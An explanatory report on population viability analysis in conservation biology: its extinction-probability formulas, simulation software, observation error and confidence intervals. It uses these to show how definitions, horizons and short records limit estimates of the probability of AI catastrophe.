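# What extinction forecasting in conservation biology teaches about estimating the probability of AI catastrophe

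## What does an extinction probability mean, and why compare it with one for AI?

Conservation biology studies why species decline and how people can prevent their loss. Since around 1980, conservation biologists have estimated probabilities of extinction, such as a 5% chance that a certain bear population will die out within a hundred years. They usually work from a short series of population counts and a partial understanding of what is killing the animals. Researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) now publish similar probabilities for humanity, with even less evidence, because no AI catastrophe has happened yet. Conservation biologists have had more than forty years to learn where their methods fail, and their experience may help in judging the AI estimates.

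Ecologists' main method for estimating extinction risk is population viability analysis (PVA), which fits a model to data on one population and gives the probability that the population will fall to a chosen size within a chosen time. Stephens's guide to the field's literature, *Population Viability Analysis*, describes the aim as finding the risk of extinction "over some given time-frame and under specified conditions", and the probability means very little if these aren't stated.

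### The four parts of an estimate

A complete extinction estimate specifies a population of known current size, a threshold that counts as extinction, a time horizon, and an assumption about what people will do during that time.

The threshold can be above zero. Morris, Doak and colleagues (1999) wrote *A Practical Handbook for Population Viability Analysis* for the staff of an American conservation charity. They point out that a species with separate sexes is effectively extinct once only one animal remains. They also allow for higher thresholds, such as the lowest number at which a rescue is still feasible. Ecologists call a population's fall below such a threshold quasi-extinction, and they use this measure partly because actual extinctions are too rare to test models on.

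An imaginary herd of 1,000 deer typically shrinks by about 5% a year, though some years are better or worse. Its managers regard the herd as lost if it falls to 50 animals, look 50 years ahead, and expect the decline to continue. A standard formula, which Morris and colleagues set out for spreadsheet users, gives a 45% probability that the herd will be lost within that time. The table shows the probability when one part of the example changes and the rest stay the same.

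| Change to the estimate | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| The herd starts at 500 animals | 66% |
| The threshold is 1 animal | 0.1% |
| The horizon is 20 years | 2% |
| The horizon is 100 years | 90% |
| People halt the decline, though good and bad years continue | 3% |

Someone who reports 45% and someone who reports 0.1% may therefore agree about everything that will happen to the herd. (The 0.1% is also too low, since this simple formula leaves out the special dangers of very small numbers.)

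Real analyses differ in the same way. In *Evaluating anthropogenic threats to endangered killer whales to inform effective recovery plans*, Lacy, Williams and colleagues (2017) simulated 100 years of the Southern Resident killer whale population, about 80 animals that live off the Pacific coast of Canada and the United States. Under current threats, the population died out in none of the simulations but ended with fewer than 30 whales in 5% of them. In a scenario with half as much salmon, constant boat noise, oil spills and ship strikes, it died out in 25% of simulations and ended with fewer than 30 whales in 70%.

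An extinction forecast can depend most on what it assumes people will do. The vaquita, a small porpoise of the Gulf of California, is down to about ten individuals because it drowns in fishing nets. Robinson, Kyriazis and colleagues simulated its next 50 years in *The critically endangered vaquita is not doomed to extinction by inbreeding depression*. The species died out in 6% of runs if the drownings stopped at once, in 27% if they fell by 90%, and in 62% if they fell by 80%. Each of these is a conditional forecast, a probability that holds only if a stated condition is met. To estimate the vaquita's actual chance of extinction, a reader must also judge, from evidence other than porpoise biology, whether the Mexican authorities will keep the nets out of the water.

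### What threatens a small population

*Estimating Risk*, by a committee of the US National Research Council, attributes almost every extinction to habitat loss, introduced species and sometimes overharvesting. These pressures shrink a population until it is so small that it can die out through bad luck.

One kind of chance is demographic stochasticity, the random variation in individual births and deaths. It matters mainly in very small populations, because in larger ones individuals' good and bad luck tends to average out. The committee puts the dividing line at roughly 100 individuals. For example, a small population can end up all one sex by chance. If each of N animals is equally likely to be male or female, the probability of this is 2 × 0.5^N, which is 1 in 16 for five animals, about 1 in 500 for ten and about 1 in 500,000 for twenty. After the dusky seaside sparrow lost its habitat,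 all its remaining offspring were of the same sex.

Environmental stochasticity is year-to-year variation in births and deaths that affects the whole population at once, as a drought or a hard winter does. Large size protects a population less against this variation, because every animal suffers in the same years. The variation can shrink a population even when average yearly growth is zero. For example, a herd that grows by half one year and shrinks by half the next loses a quarter of its animals.

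A population catastrophe is a rare event that kills a large share of a population at once, such as an epidemic or a severe fire. Ecologists call this a "catastrophe", but this report uses the longer term to distinguish it from AI catastrophe. In *Risks of Population Extinction from Demographic and Environmental Stochasticity and Random Catastrophes*, Lande (1993) showed mathematically that neither population catastrophes nor ordinary bad years are the greater danger in general. Which is greater depends on how fast the population grows, how much its growth varies, and how frequent and severe the catastrophes are. Several researchers in the 1980s had held that population catastrophes were generally the greater danger.

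Population catastrophes are hard to forecast partly because short records tend to miss them. An event with a 2% chance of happening each year has an 82% chance of being absent from any ten years of counts. Morris and colleagues warn that where catastrophes do occur, estimates from short records will probably understate the risk.

Inbreeding adds a genetic danger. When few animals remain, relatives mate, and their young more often inherit two copies of the same harmful gene variant and so survive or breed less well. This loss, called inbreeding depression, can dominate a forecast. In *The genetic status and rescue measure for a geographically isolated population*, a simulated small group of Amur tigers went extinct within a century in 98% of runs with inbreeding depression and 13.5% of runs without it. Inbreeding depression seems to threaten the vaquita less. Robinson and colleagues read the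 genomes of 20 vaquitas and concluded that the species carries relatively few hidden harmful variants because it has been rare for tens of thousands of years. In their simulations with drownings cut by 90%, the extinction probability rose from 27% to 52% when they assumed a historical population twenty times larger.

Most PVAs also assume stationarity, meaning that the process behind past data will keep the same averages and variability. The killer whale forecasts show how much this assumption matters. Lacy and colleagues used birth and death rates from 1976 to 2014 and projected almost no growth. They cite an earlier projection of 1% growth a year, based on rates up to 2011, and an official review that expected a decline of 0.65% a year if the rates of 2011 to 2016 persisted. All three forecasts were for the same population, which had unusually good counts, but they differed because nobody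 could say which past period the future would resemble.

### How population viability analysis arose

In the 1970s biologists grew more worried about extinction and began to study why small populations are fragile. To put a number on how small is too small, the American ecologist Mark Shaffer in 1981 defined a minimum viable population as the smallest isolated population with a 99% chance of lasting 1,000 years despite foreseeable chance events. Flather, Hayward and colleagues write in *Minimum viable populations* (2011) that he chose both figures "tentatively and arbitrarily", because how much risk to accept is a question for society as well as for science. Later researchers mostly settled on a 5% risk of extinction over 50 to 100 years.

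Shaffer then applied the idea to the grizzly bears of Yellowstone National Park. For *Determining Minimum Viable Population Sizes for the Grizzly Bear* (1983), he built a computer simulation from published data on the bears' numbers, ages, reproduction and deaths. He concluded that a population of 35 to 70 bears would have a 95% chance of surviving for at least a century. Stephens calls this arguably the first population viability analysis (PVA), a name that Michael Gilpin and Michael Soulé introduced in a 1986 chapter. In 1982, Lev Ginzburg and colleagues had proposed judging a project's environmental impact by how much it changes the probability of quasi-extinction.

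The method then spread through software. Vortex, the free program that Lacy and colleagues used, simulates the life of every animal in a population and repeats the simulation thousands of times. Conservation planners have used it to set recovery goals for animals including the Mexican wolf and the Florida panther. Extinction probabilities also became useful in law, because the risk of extinction is central to how American agencies apply the Endangered Species Act.

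One of the most influential early analyses compared protecting loggerhead sea turtle nestlings on beaches with preventing older turtles from dying in fishing trawls, to see which would help the species more. According to Morris and colleagues, it played a critical role in supporting legislation against the trawl deaths. The comparison concerned relative risk, meaning how the probability of an event differs between two options or cases. Absolute risk is the probability of the event itself. A model can estimate absolute risk badly and still put the options in the right order. Flather and colleagues describe how early hopes for minimum viable populations faded as biologists saw how imprecise and inaccurate the underlying probabilities often were, and how many came to regard PVA as best suited to ranking.

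When data are insufficient, some ecologists use structured expert elicitation, a fixed procedure for collecting, discussing, revising and combining experts' numerical judgements. Lacy and colleagues accept expert opinion as a supplement to existing data, but not as a replacement.

### What counts as an AI catastrophe

AI catastrophe means very large harm to humanity caused by AI. As in the deer example, this definition needs a threshold, and forecasters do not agree on one. Some count any event that kills a tenth of all people, while others count only human extinction. Philosophers often use the term "existential catastrophe", which also covers outcomes in which humanity survives but permanently loses most of its potential.

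Forecasts also cover different periods. Some run to 2100, others cover the next hundred years, and a few have no end date. The cause can be vague as well. A forecast may cover only AI systems that escape human control, or it may include wars and engineered diseases that AI made easier. Published figures differ by orders of magnitude, partly because people have answered different questions. To use invented numbers, one person could consistently give 8% to the death of a tenth of humanity by 2100, 2% to extinction by 2100 and 0.5% to extinction by 2050. Any of the three might appear in a headline as that person's estimate of the risk from AI.

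The assumption about how people will act is the easiest to leave out. A forecast that assumes companies will build ever more capable systems with little regulation differs from one that expects governments to step in. A forecast for the vaquita likewise depends on what it assumes about people's use of fishing nets, but with AI the people whose conduct decides the outcome are also the population at risk.

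### The case for the comparison

Conservation biologists and AI forecasters both estimate the probability of rare, irreversible events from short records, and the mechanisms are disputed in both fields. When Morris and colleagues asked conservation staff for typical data on rare species, they received 26 data sets. The longest covered 13 years, and only one had more than three years of data from more than eight sites. Ecologists have still had to make forecasts for the next fifty or hundred years, often while disagreeing about what was driving a species' decline. AI forecasters are in a similar position, with the added difficulty that the systems they worry about most may not exist yet.

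Ecology, however, has the great advantage of a large number of cases. Biologists have counted many populations for decades, and some of them have collapsed. An ecologist can therefore fit a model to the early part of a record and check its predictions against the later part, a retrospective test that no one can run for AI catastrophe.

The analogy is between methods of estimation, not between humanity and an animal population. A model of grizzly bears contains no information about what advanced AI will do, but it can show what tends to happen to a probability when someone fits a model to twelve data points and projects it a century ahead, a problem that is not specific to bears.

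Ecologists check such probabilities for three qualities. Suppose they follow 100 populations for 20 years and 20 fall below the threshold. Forecaster A gave every population a 20% chance of doing so. A's forecasts are well calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the events happened, but they are useless for deciding which population to save.

Forecaster B gave 40 of the populations a probability of 80% and the other 60 a probability of 40%. In the first group, 18 populations (45%) fell below the threshold; in the second, only 2 (about 3%) did. B's probabilities were far too high, so they were poorly calibrated, but they do show discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to the cases in which the event then happens. A manager with money for 40 populations would do much better with B's list than with A's.

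Precision is how narrow the interval around an estimate is, whether or not the estimate is right. An ecologist who reports a 20% risk of collapse, with an interval from 18% to 22%, has made a precise estimate, but it is wrong if half of the populations with that estimate then collapse. An interval from 1% to 90% would have contained the true frequency but given the manager almost no information.

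Checking a stated probability takes many cases. If a single population had a stated extinction risk of 20% and died out, the forecaster may have been mistaken, or the one-in-five event may have happened. Ecologists can address this problem by pooling populations. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have only one humanity to observe, so the best they can do is score their predictions of smaller, more frequent events and argue that skill at predicting those carries over to catastrophe.

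## How do ecologists calculate an extinction probability?

The 45% chance of losing the imaginary deer herd came from a formula that needs little more than yearly counts. If ecologists also know how often the animals breed and die at each age, they can simulate the population on a computer instead. Ecologists can use the formula for more species, because counts are the most common kind of data on rare species. Morris and colleagues recommend having at least ten years of counts.

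### From counts to a growth rate

Populations grow by multiplication, so ecologists start by taking logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. For example, a herd that grows by half one year and shrinks by half the next changes by +0.405 and then −0.693 on the natural log scale. The total is −0.288, which means the herd lost a quarter of its animals.

For each pair of successive counts, the ecologist divides the later count by the earlier one and takes the logarithm. The mean of these yearly log growth rates, μ, measures the trend, and their variance, σ², measures how much good and bad years differ. *Estimation of growth and extinction parameters for endangered species* (Dennis, Munholland and Scott, 1991) gave conservation biologists a simple way to estimate both numbers, even from records with missing years. By 2003 researchers had published such analyses for more than 60 species,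 almost all mammals and birds, according to *The Problems and Potential of Count-Based Population Viability Analyses* (Elderd, Shahani and Doak, 2003).

The only plant among them was Knowlton's cactus, which grows at a single known site in New Mexico. A botanist counted 231 plants in his sample plots in 1986 and 323 in 1997. In most years the number changed by a tenth or less, but in 1996 it fell from 382 to 278, a log growth rate of −0.32. From this record Morris and colleagues estimated a mean log growth rate of 0.030, or about 3% a year, with a variance of 0.021.

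The estimated mean depends only on the first and last counts, because the yearly changes between them add up to the total change. The counts in between affect only the variance. If the cactus record had stopped in 1994, at 411 plants, the mean would have been 0.072.

### The formula

The formula treats the logarithm of population size as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm moves by μ plus a random amount with variance σ². After t years its possible values form a bell curve (a normal distribution) centred μt from its starting value, with standard deviation σ√t. The spread grows with the square root of time because good and bad years partly cancel out.

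Ecologists want the probability that the walk reaches the threshold at any time up to year t, which mathematicians call a first-passage probability. Russell Lande and Steven Orzack applied the formula to extinction in 1988. In notation close to that of Hakoyama (2025), in *Confidence Intervals for Extinction Risk*, it is:

P = Φ( (−d − μt) / (σ√t) ) + exp(−2μd / σ²) × Φ( (−d + μt) / (σ√t) )

- P is the probability that the population falls to the threshold within t years.
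- d is the natural logarithm of the starting size divided by the threshold, so it measures how far the population has to fall.
- μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the yearly log growth rate, and σ is the square root of σ².
- Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given number. For example, Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(−2) is about 0.02.
- exp means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power in the brackets.

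The first term is the probability that the population is below the threshold in year t. The second term covers walks that reached the threshold earlier but are back above it in year t. A real herd that has died out cannot recover, so these walks also count as extinctions. If μ is zero, a walk that reaches the threshold is equally likely to end above or below it, so the two terms are equal. If μ is negative, most walks that reach the threshold end below it, so the second term is smaller.

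The deer herd has 1,000 animals and a threshold of 50, so d is the logarithm of 20, about 3.00. The horizon is 50 years. With a variance of 0.04, σ is 0.2 and σ√t is 1.41. The table gives the probability for two trends.

| | μ = −0.05 | μ = −0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Median size after 50 years, ignoring the threshold | 82 | 368 |
| Below the threshold in year 50 | Φ(−0.351) = 0.363 | Φ(−1.411) = 0.079 |
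| Touched the threshold but above it in year 50 | 1,789 × Φ(−3.886) = 0.091 | 20 × Φ(−2.825) = 0.047 |
| Probability of losing the herd | 0.45 | 0.13 |

The two trends differ by three percentage points a year, which is too little to detect reliably in a ten-year record, but one extinction probability is more than three times the other.

A random walk with zero or negative drift is certain to reach the threshold eventually. With positive drift, the probability that it ever does is exp(−2μd / σ²). For Knowlton's cactus and a threshold of 10 plants, Morris and colleagues put this probability at about 1 in 70,000. Elderd and colleagues worked through an invented lily population whose mean log growth rate, 0.085, was almost three times the cactus's, but its variance was 3.22 and its probability of eventual extinction was 76%.

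Some analyses calculate how soon a population would go extinct, assuming that it eventually does, and readers can easily mistake the result for the risk of extinction. In an example from Hakoyama, a growing population of 100 animals has a 0.0066% chance of falling to one animal within 50 years. Few such populations ever fall that far, but among those that do, 66% do so within 50 years. Mistaking the 66% for the population's risk would overestimate it ten-thousandfold.

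Holmes, Sabo and colleagues (2007) argue in *A statistical approach to quasi-extinction forecasting* that a formula with no ages, seasons or predators can often describe a real population. They give the same reason that explains why averages of large samples follow a bell curve whatever the original data look like. A population's log growth over many years is the sum of many yearly changes, so the details of each change matter less and less. The researchers simulated salmon with several life stages and a group of 49 linked populations that declined at different speeds. In both cases, the simple model closely matched how often the simulated populations fell by 20%, 75% and 90%. They restrict the argument to quasi-extinction thresholds high enough for demographic stochasticity to be unimportant.

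Ecologists can apply the formula even to a population they have counted only once, by using the mean and variance from another population. Morris and colleagues did this for about 10 adult female grizzly bears in the Selkirk Mountains of British Columbia, using figures from Yellowstone, which had 47 adult females. They calculated that the Selkirk population was 31 times as likely as Yellowstone's to die out within a century. The comparison holds only if the two places have similar weather, habitat and human pressures.

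### Simulating births and deaths

The formula describes a single population and has no term for nest survival, so ecologists cannot use it to predict what would happen if managers moved animals between reserves or protected nests. For such questions they use simulation programs such as Vortex and RAMAS. Vortex simulates each animal separately, while RAMAS usually tracks the number of animals in each age group or life stage.

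A Vortex user enters the starting number of males and females of each age, the birth and death rates, how much those rates vary from year to year, and how many animals the habitat can support. *Vortex In More Detail*, by the Conservation Planning Specialist Group (CPSG), lists the events of one simulated year in order. Animals choose mates and breed, some animals die, and the survivors become a year older. Some may then move to other populations, and managers may remove or add animals. If the population now exceeds what the habitat can support, the program removes the excess at random.

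The program simulates both kinds of everyday chance with random draws. Suppose adult females have an average survival rate of 90%. To represent environmental stochasticity, the program might draw a rate of 84% for one year and apply it to all of them. It then represents demographic stochasticity by drawing a random number for each female to decide whether she survives, given her 84% chance. If the herd has only five females, there is an 18% chance that two or more die that year.

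The program runs the simulation many times, and the share of runs that end in extinction is the estimated probability. If the population goes extinct in 130 of 1,000 runs, the estimate is 13%. With that many runs, chance adds an error of about two percentage points either way. More runs would shrink this error but would not correct a wrong death rate. By default, Vortex counts a population as extinct when only one sex remains, and users can set a higher threshold.

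Simulations can also include density dependence, meaning that growth changes with crowding. A crowded population runs short of food or space, so it cannot grow without limit as a random walk with positive drift can. When a population shrinks, the survivors can benefit from having more food each, but they can also suffer if mates become hard to find or the group becomes too small to fend off predators. Ginzburg, Ferson and Akcakaya, in *Reconstructibility of Density Dependence and the Conservative Assessment of Extinction Risks*, warn that the probability of extinction is sensitive to both the presence and the form of density dependence. An ecologist must therefore estimate how crowding affects growth, which means estimating at least one more number from the same short record of counts.

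For several linked populations, ecologists must specify how many animals move between them and how closely their good and bad years coincide. Three populations that each have a 20% chance of dying out have a 0.8% chance of all dying out if their fates are independent, but a 20% chance if one drought would kill all three. None of the data sets that conservation staff sent to Morris and colleagues included information on movement between populations.

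To model inbreeding, Vortex gives every founding animal two unique copies of an imaginary gene and passes them down the generations. An animal that inherits the same copy from both parents is inbred, and the program lowers its chance of survival. The size of the reduction depends on the number of "lethal equivalents", a measure of the hidden harmful gene variants that an average animal carries. The program's default is 3.14, which makes the young of a brother and sister about a third less likely to survive. *Vortex Computer Simulation*, a set of course notes from the University of Maryland, says the number of lethal equivalents is "very difficult to find for a given species" and advises students to keep the default if they can't find it. Inbreeding can dominate a forecast, as it did for the simulated Amur tigers, so the default value can determine the result.

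### How a population catastrophe enters the model

In Vortex, a user defines a population catastrophe by its yearly probability and its severity. The severity consists of two multipliers, one for reproduction and one for survival, that apply in the year of the event. A multiplier of 1 leaves the normal rate unchanged, and a multiplier of 0 reduces it to zero. One input file, published as *Appendix 2* to an article in *Ecology and Society*, includes an event with a 2% yearly probability and a survival multiplier of 0.272. An animal with a normal survival chance of 90% would have a 24% chance in such a year. The file specifies 1,000 runs of 235 years, so an average run would contain about five of these events.

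Hardly any wildlife record is long enough to provide good estimates of how often rare events happen and how severe they are. An event with a 2% yearly probability happens about twice a century, so even a hundred-year record would give ecologists only about two cases for judging severity. They often have to borrow figures from other species or choose a plausible round number.

A simple model by Lande shows how much depends on the choice. Each event multiplies the population by the share that survives, which subtracts a fixed amount from the population's logarithm. The long-run growth rate is the growth rate between events minus the product of that amount and the yearly frequency of events. The table applies the model to an invented population that grows by about 3% a year between events.

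| Yearly frequency of events | Share killed | Long-run growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | +3.0% |
| 0.02 | 50% | +1.6% |
| 0.02 | 80% | −0.2% |
| 0.05 | 50% | −0.5% |

Ten quiet years of observing this population would be consistent with any of the four rows, but the sign of the growth rate affects what managers should do. Lande found that if long-run growth is clearly positive, a modest increase in the number of animals the habitat can support may greatly lengthen the expected time to extinction. If growth is negative, more habitat helps little. At −5% a year, doubling the population adds only about 14 years, whether from 100 to 200 or from 10,000 to 20,000.

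Researchers have calculated how guesses about the severity of catastrophes affect a viability analysis of the Roanoke logperch, an endangered stream fish. The main catastrophes were fish kills caused by people. The smallest population that counted as viable ranged from 200 to 4,200 fish, depending on the severity the researchers assumed.

Analysts must also decide which past disasters to include in the data. Morris and colleagues used cactus counts from ten plots and left out an eleventh, where poachers had taken every plant in 1996. They say the very low risk they calculated holds only if poaching can be prevented. Leaving out a disaster is reasonable if it is unlikely to happen again, but analysts can't tell from the counts whether it will.

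### Separating real changes from miscounts

Observers can miss plants hidden behind other plants, or count a moving animal twice. These mistakes, called observation error, make a population look more variable than it is. If a herd stays at 1,000 animals but one year's team counts 1,100, the record shows growth of 10% followed by a fall of 9%.

*Beyond Theory to Application and Evaluation* (Holmes, 2004) explains that a single miscount distorts two growth rates, so the variance calculated directly from the counts is on average the real variance plus twice the variance of the counting errors. The deer herd has a mean growth rate of −0.02 and a real variance of 0.04. If its observers are typically wrong by about 14%, the error variance is 0.02 and the apparent variance doubles to 0.08. This raises the estimated probability of losing the herd from 13% to 26%. An error variance of 0.1, which Holmes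 treats as the low end of the realistic range for salmon surveys, would raise it to 49%.

Ecologists can still separate real changes from miscounts, because only real changes accumulate over time. In the example with an error variance of 0.02, the log ratio of counts one year apart has a variance of 0.08. This rises to 0.12, 0.16 and 0.20 for counts two, three and four years apart. Plotted against the number of years between counts, these variances form a straight line. Its slope is 0.04, the real variance, and its value at a gap of zero years is also 0.04, which is twice the error variance. Holmes (2001), in *Estimating risks in declining populations with poor data*, uses the slope of this line to estimate the real variance.

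In a short record, the points scatter so much that the slope can be negative, which is impossible for a variance. Holmes therefore first replaces each count with a running sum of several consecutive counts. This averages out much of the counting error. It also helps when observers can see only part of the population, such as the salmon that return to spawn or the turtles that come ashore to nest. The slope is still needed to separate the two variances, because a running sum smooths away real variation along with the errors. In simulations with perfect counts, the variance of four-count sums was about 75% too low.

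The combined method is still only approximate. In Holmes's simulations, it returned on average half the real variance plus 15% of the error variance. If the errors have ten times the variance of the real changes, the estimate is therefore about twice the true value, whereas calculating the variance directly from the counts would give 21 times the true value. For simulated chinook salmon with a true variance of 0.033, the direct calculation typically gave 0.35 even when every spawning fish was counted correctly, because the number of spawners rises and falls in cycles that the whole population does not share. With large counting errors, the direct calculation gave 2.02.

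Holmes also tested a Kalman filter, a standard statistical method that estimates the real variance and the error variance together. With 20 years of salmon counts, it often estimated that the real variance was close to zero and that all the variation came from miscounts. This problem largely disappeared with 100 years of counts.

### What the methods assume

Morris et al. and Elderd et al. list several other assumptions the formula needs besides stationarity. When one of these assumptions fails, an ecologist can often tell whether the estimate is too high or too low.

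| Assumption | How it can fail | Usual effect on the estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Observers count a constant share of the population | Many living seeds lie uncounted in the soil | Too high |
| The variation in the counts is real | Observers miscount | Too high |
| The record includes the full range of years | A short record misses extreme years or population catastrophes | Too low |
| One year's growth says nothing about the next | Droughts last several years | Too low |
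| Crowding does not affect growth | Survivors of a decline have more food | Too high |
| | Survivors of a decline cannot find mates | Too low |
| Individual luck does not matter | Only a few animals are left | Too low |

Because of the last assumption, the formula is least trustworthy for the final stage of a decline. *Density-Dependent Demographic Variation Determines Extinction Rate of Experimental Populations* (Drake 2005) found that forecasts for laboratory populations of water fleas were severely biased when they left out demographic stochasticity. Holmes advises caution about using the formula to predict a decline to a single individual, because a record from a fairly large population contains little information about what happens when only a few animals remain.

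A simulation can drop many of these assumptions, but its user must then supply a number for each process that the formula left out. Vortex, for instance, can include a shrinking habitat if the user enters the rate of shrinkage. Holmes and colleagues point out that for most threatened species, biologists lack the data to estimate many of these inputs and have to choose the values themselves. Standard statistics cannot show how uncertain a chosen value is, so biologists can only vary it and see how much the extinction probability changes.

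## How precise can an estimate from a short record be?

The 45% chance of losing the deer herd was calculated as if the mean log growth rate were known to be −0.05. Managers would have to estimate that rate, and their estimate would depend on which years they happened to observe. If they had 25 accurate yearly counts, which give 24 yearly changes, and knew the variance exactly, the standard error of their estimated mean would be σ/√24, or about 0.04. The standard error measures how far such an estimate typically falls from the truth, so the true growth rate could easily be anywhere from −0.13 to +0.03. The probability of losing the herd within 50 years is 99.6% at −0.13 and 0.2% at +0.03.

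The range from 0.2% to 99.6% is a 95% confidence interval. If the managers could repeat the exercise with many new 25-year records, 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true probability. This interval is so wide that it excludes almost no possible values. Ecologists have argued since 1999 about whether extinction estimates are usually this imprecise, with the latest substantial contribution published in 2026.

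### The minimum interval

In *Is it meaningful to estimate a probability of extinction?* (1999), the ecologist Donald Ludwig found that short records left very wide intervals around the estimated probability. As Hakoyama recounts, Ludwig warned that people who ignored the intervals could become too optimistic. In 2000, John Fieberg and Stephen Ellner concluded more generally that ecologists can forecast reliably only 10–20% as far ahead as their records reach back. A 25-year record would support a forecast of up to five years, and a forecast for the next century would need 500 to 1,000 years of counts.

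Fieberg and Ellner worked out the least uncertainty that an estimate can have. Ellner and Holmes (2008), in *Commentary on Holmes et al. (2007)*, restate their formula for the two ends of the interval:

Φ( Φ⁻¹(P̂) ± 1.96 × √(T/n) )

- P̂ is the estimated probability of extinction or quasi-extinction.
- T is the horizon in years.
- n is the number of yearly changes in the record, one fewer than the number of counts.
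- Φ is the bell-curve function from the extinction formula, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0.
- 1.96 is the multiplier for a 95% interval.

The error in a forecast, relative to the spread of possible outcomes, depends on how long the horizon is compared with the record. It doesn't depend on the population's variance. A more variable population has a growth rate that is harder to estimate, but its possible futures are also more spread out, and the two effects cancel. If yearly growth has standard deviation σ, a record of n years gives an error of σ/√n in the mean, which adds up to Tσ/√n over T years. The possible outcomes have a spread of σ√T, so the ratio of error to spread is √(T/n).

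With 24 yearly changes and a 10-year horizon, 1.96 × √(10/24) is 1.27. For an estimate of 50%, the interval runs from Φ(−1.27) to Φ(1.27), or 10% to 90%. For an estimate of 0.1%, Φ⁻¹ is −3.09, so the upper end is Φ(−1.82), or 3.4%. The table gives the intervals for other estimates from the same record.

| Estimated risk | Interval, 10-year horizon | Interval, 50-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% to 90% | 0.2% to 99.8% |
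| 10% | 0.5% to 49% | under 0.01% to 94% |
| 1% | 0.02% to 14% | under 0.01% to 69% |
| 0.1% | under 0.01% to 3.4% | under 0.01% to 40% |

Managers with the 0.1% estimate can be fairly confident about the next ten years, even though that is further ahead than Fieberg and Ellner's rule allows. Over 50 years, the same estimate is compatible with a 40% risk. For middling estimates, the rule permits forecasts that are still imprecise. Even when the horizon is only a tenth of the record, an estimate of 50% has an interval from 27% to 73%.

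More frequent counting would not help much. A team that counted monthly instead of yearly would learn more about the variance but nothing more about the trend, because the trend estimate depends only on the first and last counts. Hakoyama shows that adding counts within the same period soon stops narrowing the interval, whereas adding years keeps narrowing it.

These are minimum intervals because Fieberg and Ellner assumed perfect counts and a known variance. They also assumed that the population starts far above the threshold compared with the spread of its possible futures. The calculation for the deer herd dropped that assumption and used the full extinction formula, but the result was hardly better.

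### Why many real estimates looked better

Holmes and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion in 2007. They collected 63 records of at least 30 years, mostly for populations that conservation agencies had listed as endangered or threatened, and cut them into 20-year stretches. From each stretch they estimated the probability that the population would fall by 20%, 50% or 80% in the next ten years. To find the interval around each estimate, they used a parametric bootstrap, which meant generating 1,000 artificial 20-year records from the fitted model, estimating the risk again from each one, and seeing how much the estimates varied.

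Many of the intervals covered only a fraction of the range from 0 to 100%. The wide ones came mainly from estimates near 50% and from forecasts of small declines. In simulations, 20 years of data supported forecasts of up to 50 years for populations that were declining or fluctuating rapidly. Ten years of data were too few, and the estimates often clustered near 0 and 100%. Populations that wander slowly around a stable average were also hard to forecast. Their true trend is zero, but a 20-year record can easily show growth or decline, and over a long forecast that small error produces a prediction of near-certain safety or collapse.

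Holmes and colleagues attributed the disagreement to differences in how much the populations varied. They regarded a variance of 0.01 to 0.05 in the yearly log growth rate as realistic for vertebrates. The studies with the worst intervals had typically used 0.1 to 0.5, which produces fluctuations more like those of insect populations. Holmes and colleagues conceded that their optimism might reflect the kinds of animals in their data, but pointed out that conservation monitoring is biased toward the same kinds.

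This explanation seems to conflict with the minimum interval, in which the variance cancels out. Ellner and Holmes, who had been on opposite sides, wrote the 2008 paper together instead of exchanging critical commentaries. They found that the intervals from 2007 were very close to the theoretical minimum. Low variability had made estimates of 50% rarer, but no more precise. They are rarer because a population with little yearly variation mostly follows its trend, so its estimated risk stays near zero until about when the trend reaches the threshold, and then climbs quickly towards 100%.

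A population that shrinks by about 10% a year would, on trend, reach a threshold of a tenth of its current size in 23 years. The table shows the results of applying Ellner and Holmes's method to 25 error-free counts of such a population, for two values of σ. The smaller value is the median for the vertebrates in the 2007 study.

| σ | 95% confident that the risk is below 5% | Interval wider than 80 percentage points | 95% confident that the risk is above 95% |
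|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | Up to 14 years | 20 to 28 years | From about 43 years |
| 0.25 | Up to 6 years | 15 to 51 years | From about 490 years |

For the less variable population, the record supports useful statements about the next decade and the middle of the century, but not about the years around the expected crossing. For the more variable one, it supports almost no useful statements beyond six years. Ellner and Holmes advise analysts to work out which horizons and thresholds allow useful estimates before choosing them, and to ask how much time remains before the population may be in danger. This is sensible when analysts are free to choose, but a manager who has to estimate what will happen by year 25 still faces the wide interval.

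### Allowing for an unknown variance

In practice, ecologists estimate the variance from the same short record as the trend. Hakoyama tested how much this matters by simulating 2,688 combinations of trend, variance, starting size, horizon and record length, with 10,000 sets of estimates for each. A 95% interval should miss the true probability 5% of the time. The minimum interval missed it 27% of the time on average and 84% of the time in the worst case, while a common form of the parametric bootstrap missed it 9% of the time. Many published intervals may therefore be too narrow, even when they are discouragingly wide.

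Hakoyama's alternative is the w-z method, which appeared as a preprint in 2025 and which Hakoyama published in the journal *Methods in Ecology and Evolution* in 2026. It missed the true probability 5.3% of the time on average and never more than 7.6%. The method replaces the quantities in the extinction formula with two numbers:

w = (d + μt) / (σ√t)

z = (d − μt) / (σ√t)

As before, d is the logarithm of the starting size divided by the threshold, and t is the horizon. w is how far above the threshold the trend would leave the population at the horizon, in units of the spread of possible outcomes, and z is the same distance with the trend reversed. The extinction probability depends only on w and z. For the deer herd, w is 0.35 and z is 3.89.

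An ecologist estimates w and z from the record. Each estimate follows a noncentral t distribution, which allows for errors in both the trend and the variance, so the ecologist can calculate a 95% interval for each number. The extinction formula then gives the lower end of the risk from the highest w and the lowest z in those intervals, and the upper end from the lowest w and the highest z. The method pairs them this way because an overestimated trend makes w too high and z too low. When z is very large, it hardly affects the risk, which is close to Φ(−w).

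For most declining populations, the interval is widest when w is near zero. The trend then takes the population almost exactly to the threshold at the horizon, so a small error in the trend can change whether the population is projected to end above or below it. The deer herd is in this position. If w were 8, the estimated risk would be tiny, and w could be wrong by several units before the risk became large. A short record can therefore give a narrow interval only when the risk is very low or very high.

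Hakoyama calculates that if the true risk is very small, a record only 10–20% as long as the forecast horizon can be enough to show that the risk is below 10%. Fieberg and Ellner's rule instead limits the horizon to 10–20% of the record's length. With 20 years of data, their rule allows forecasts of two to four years, whereas Hakoyama's most favourable cases extend to 100 or 200 years.

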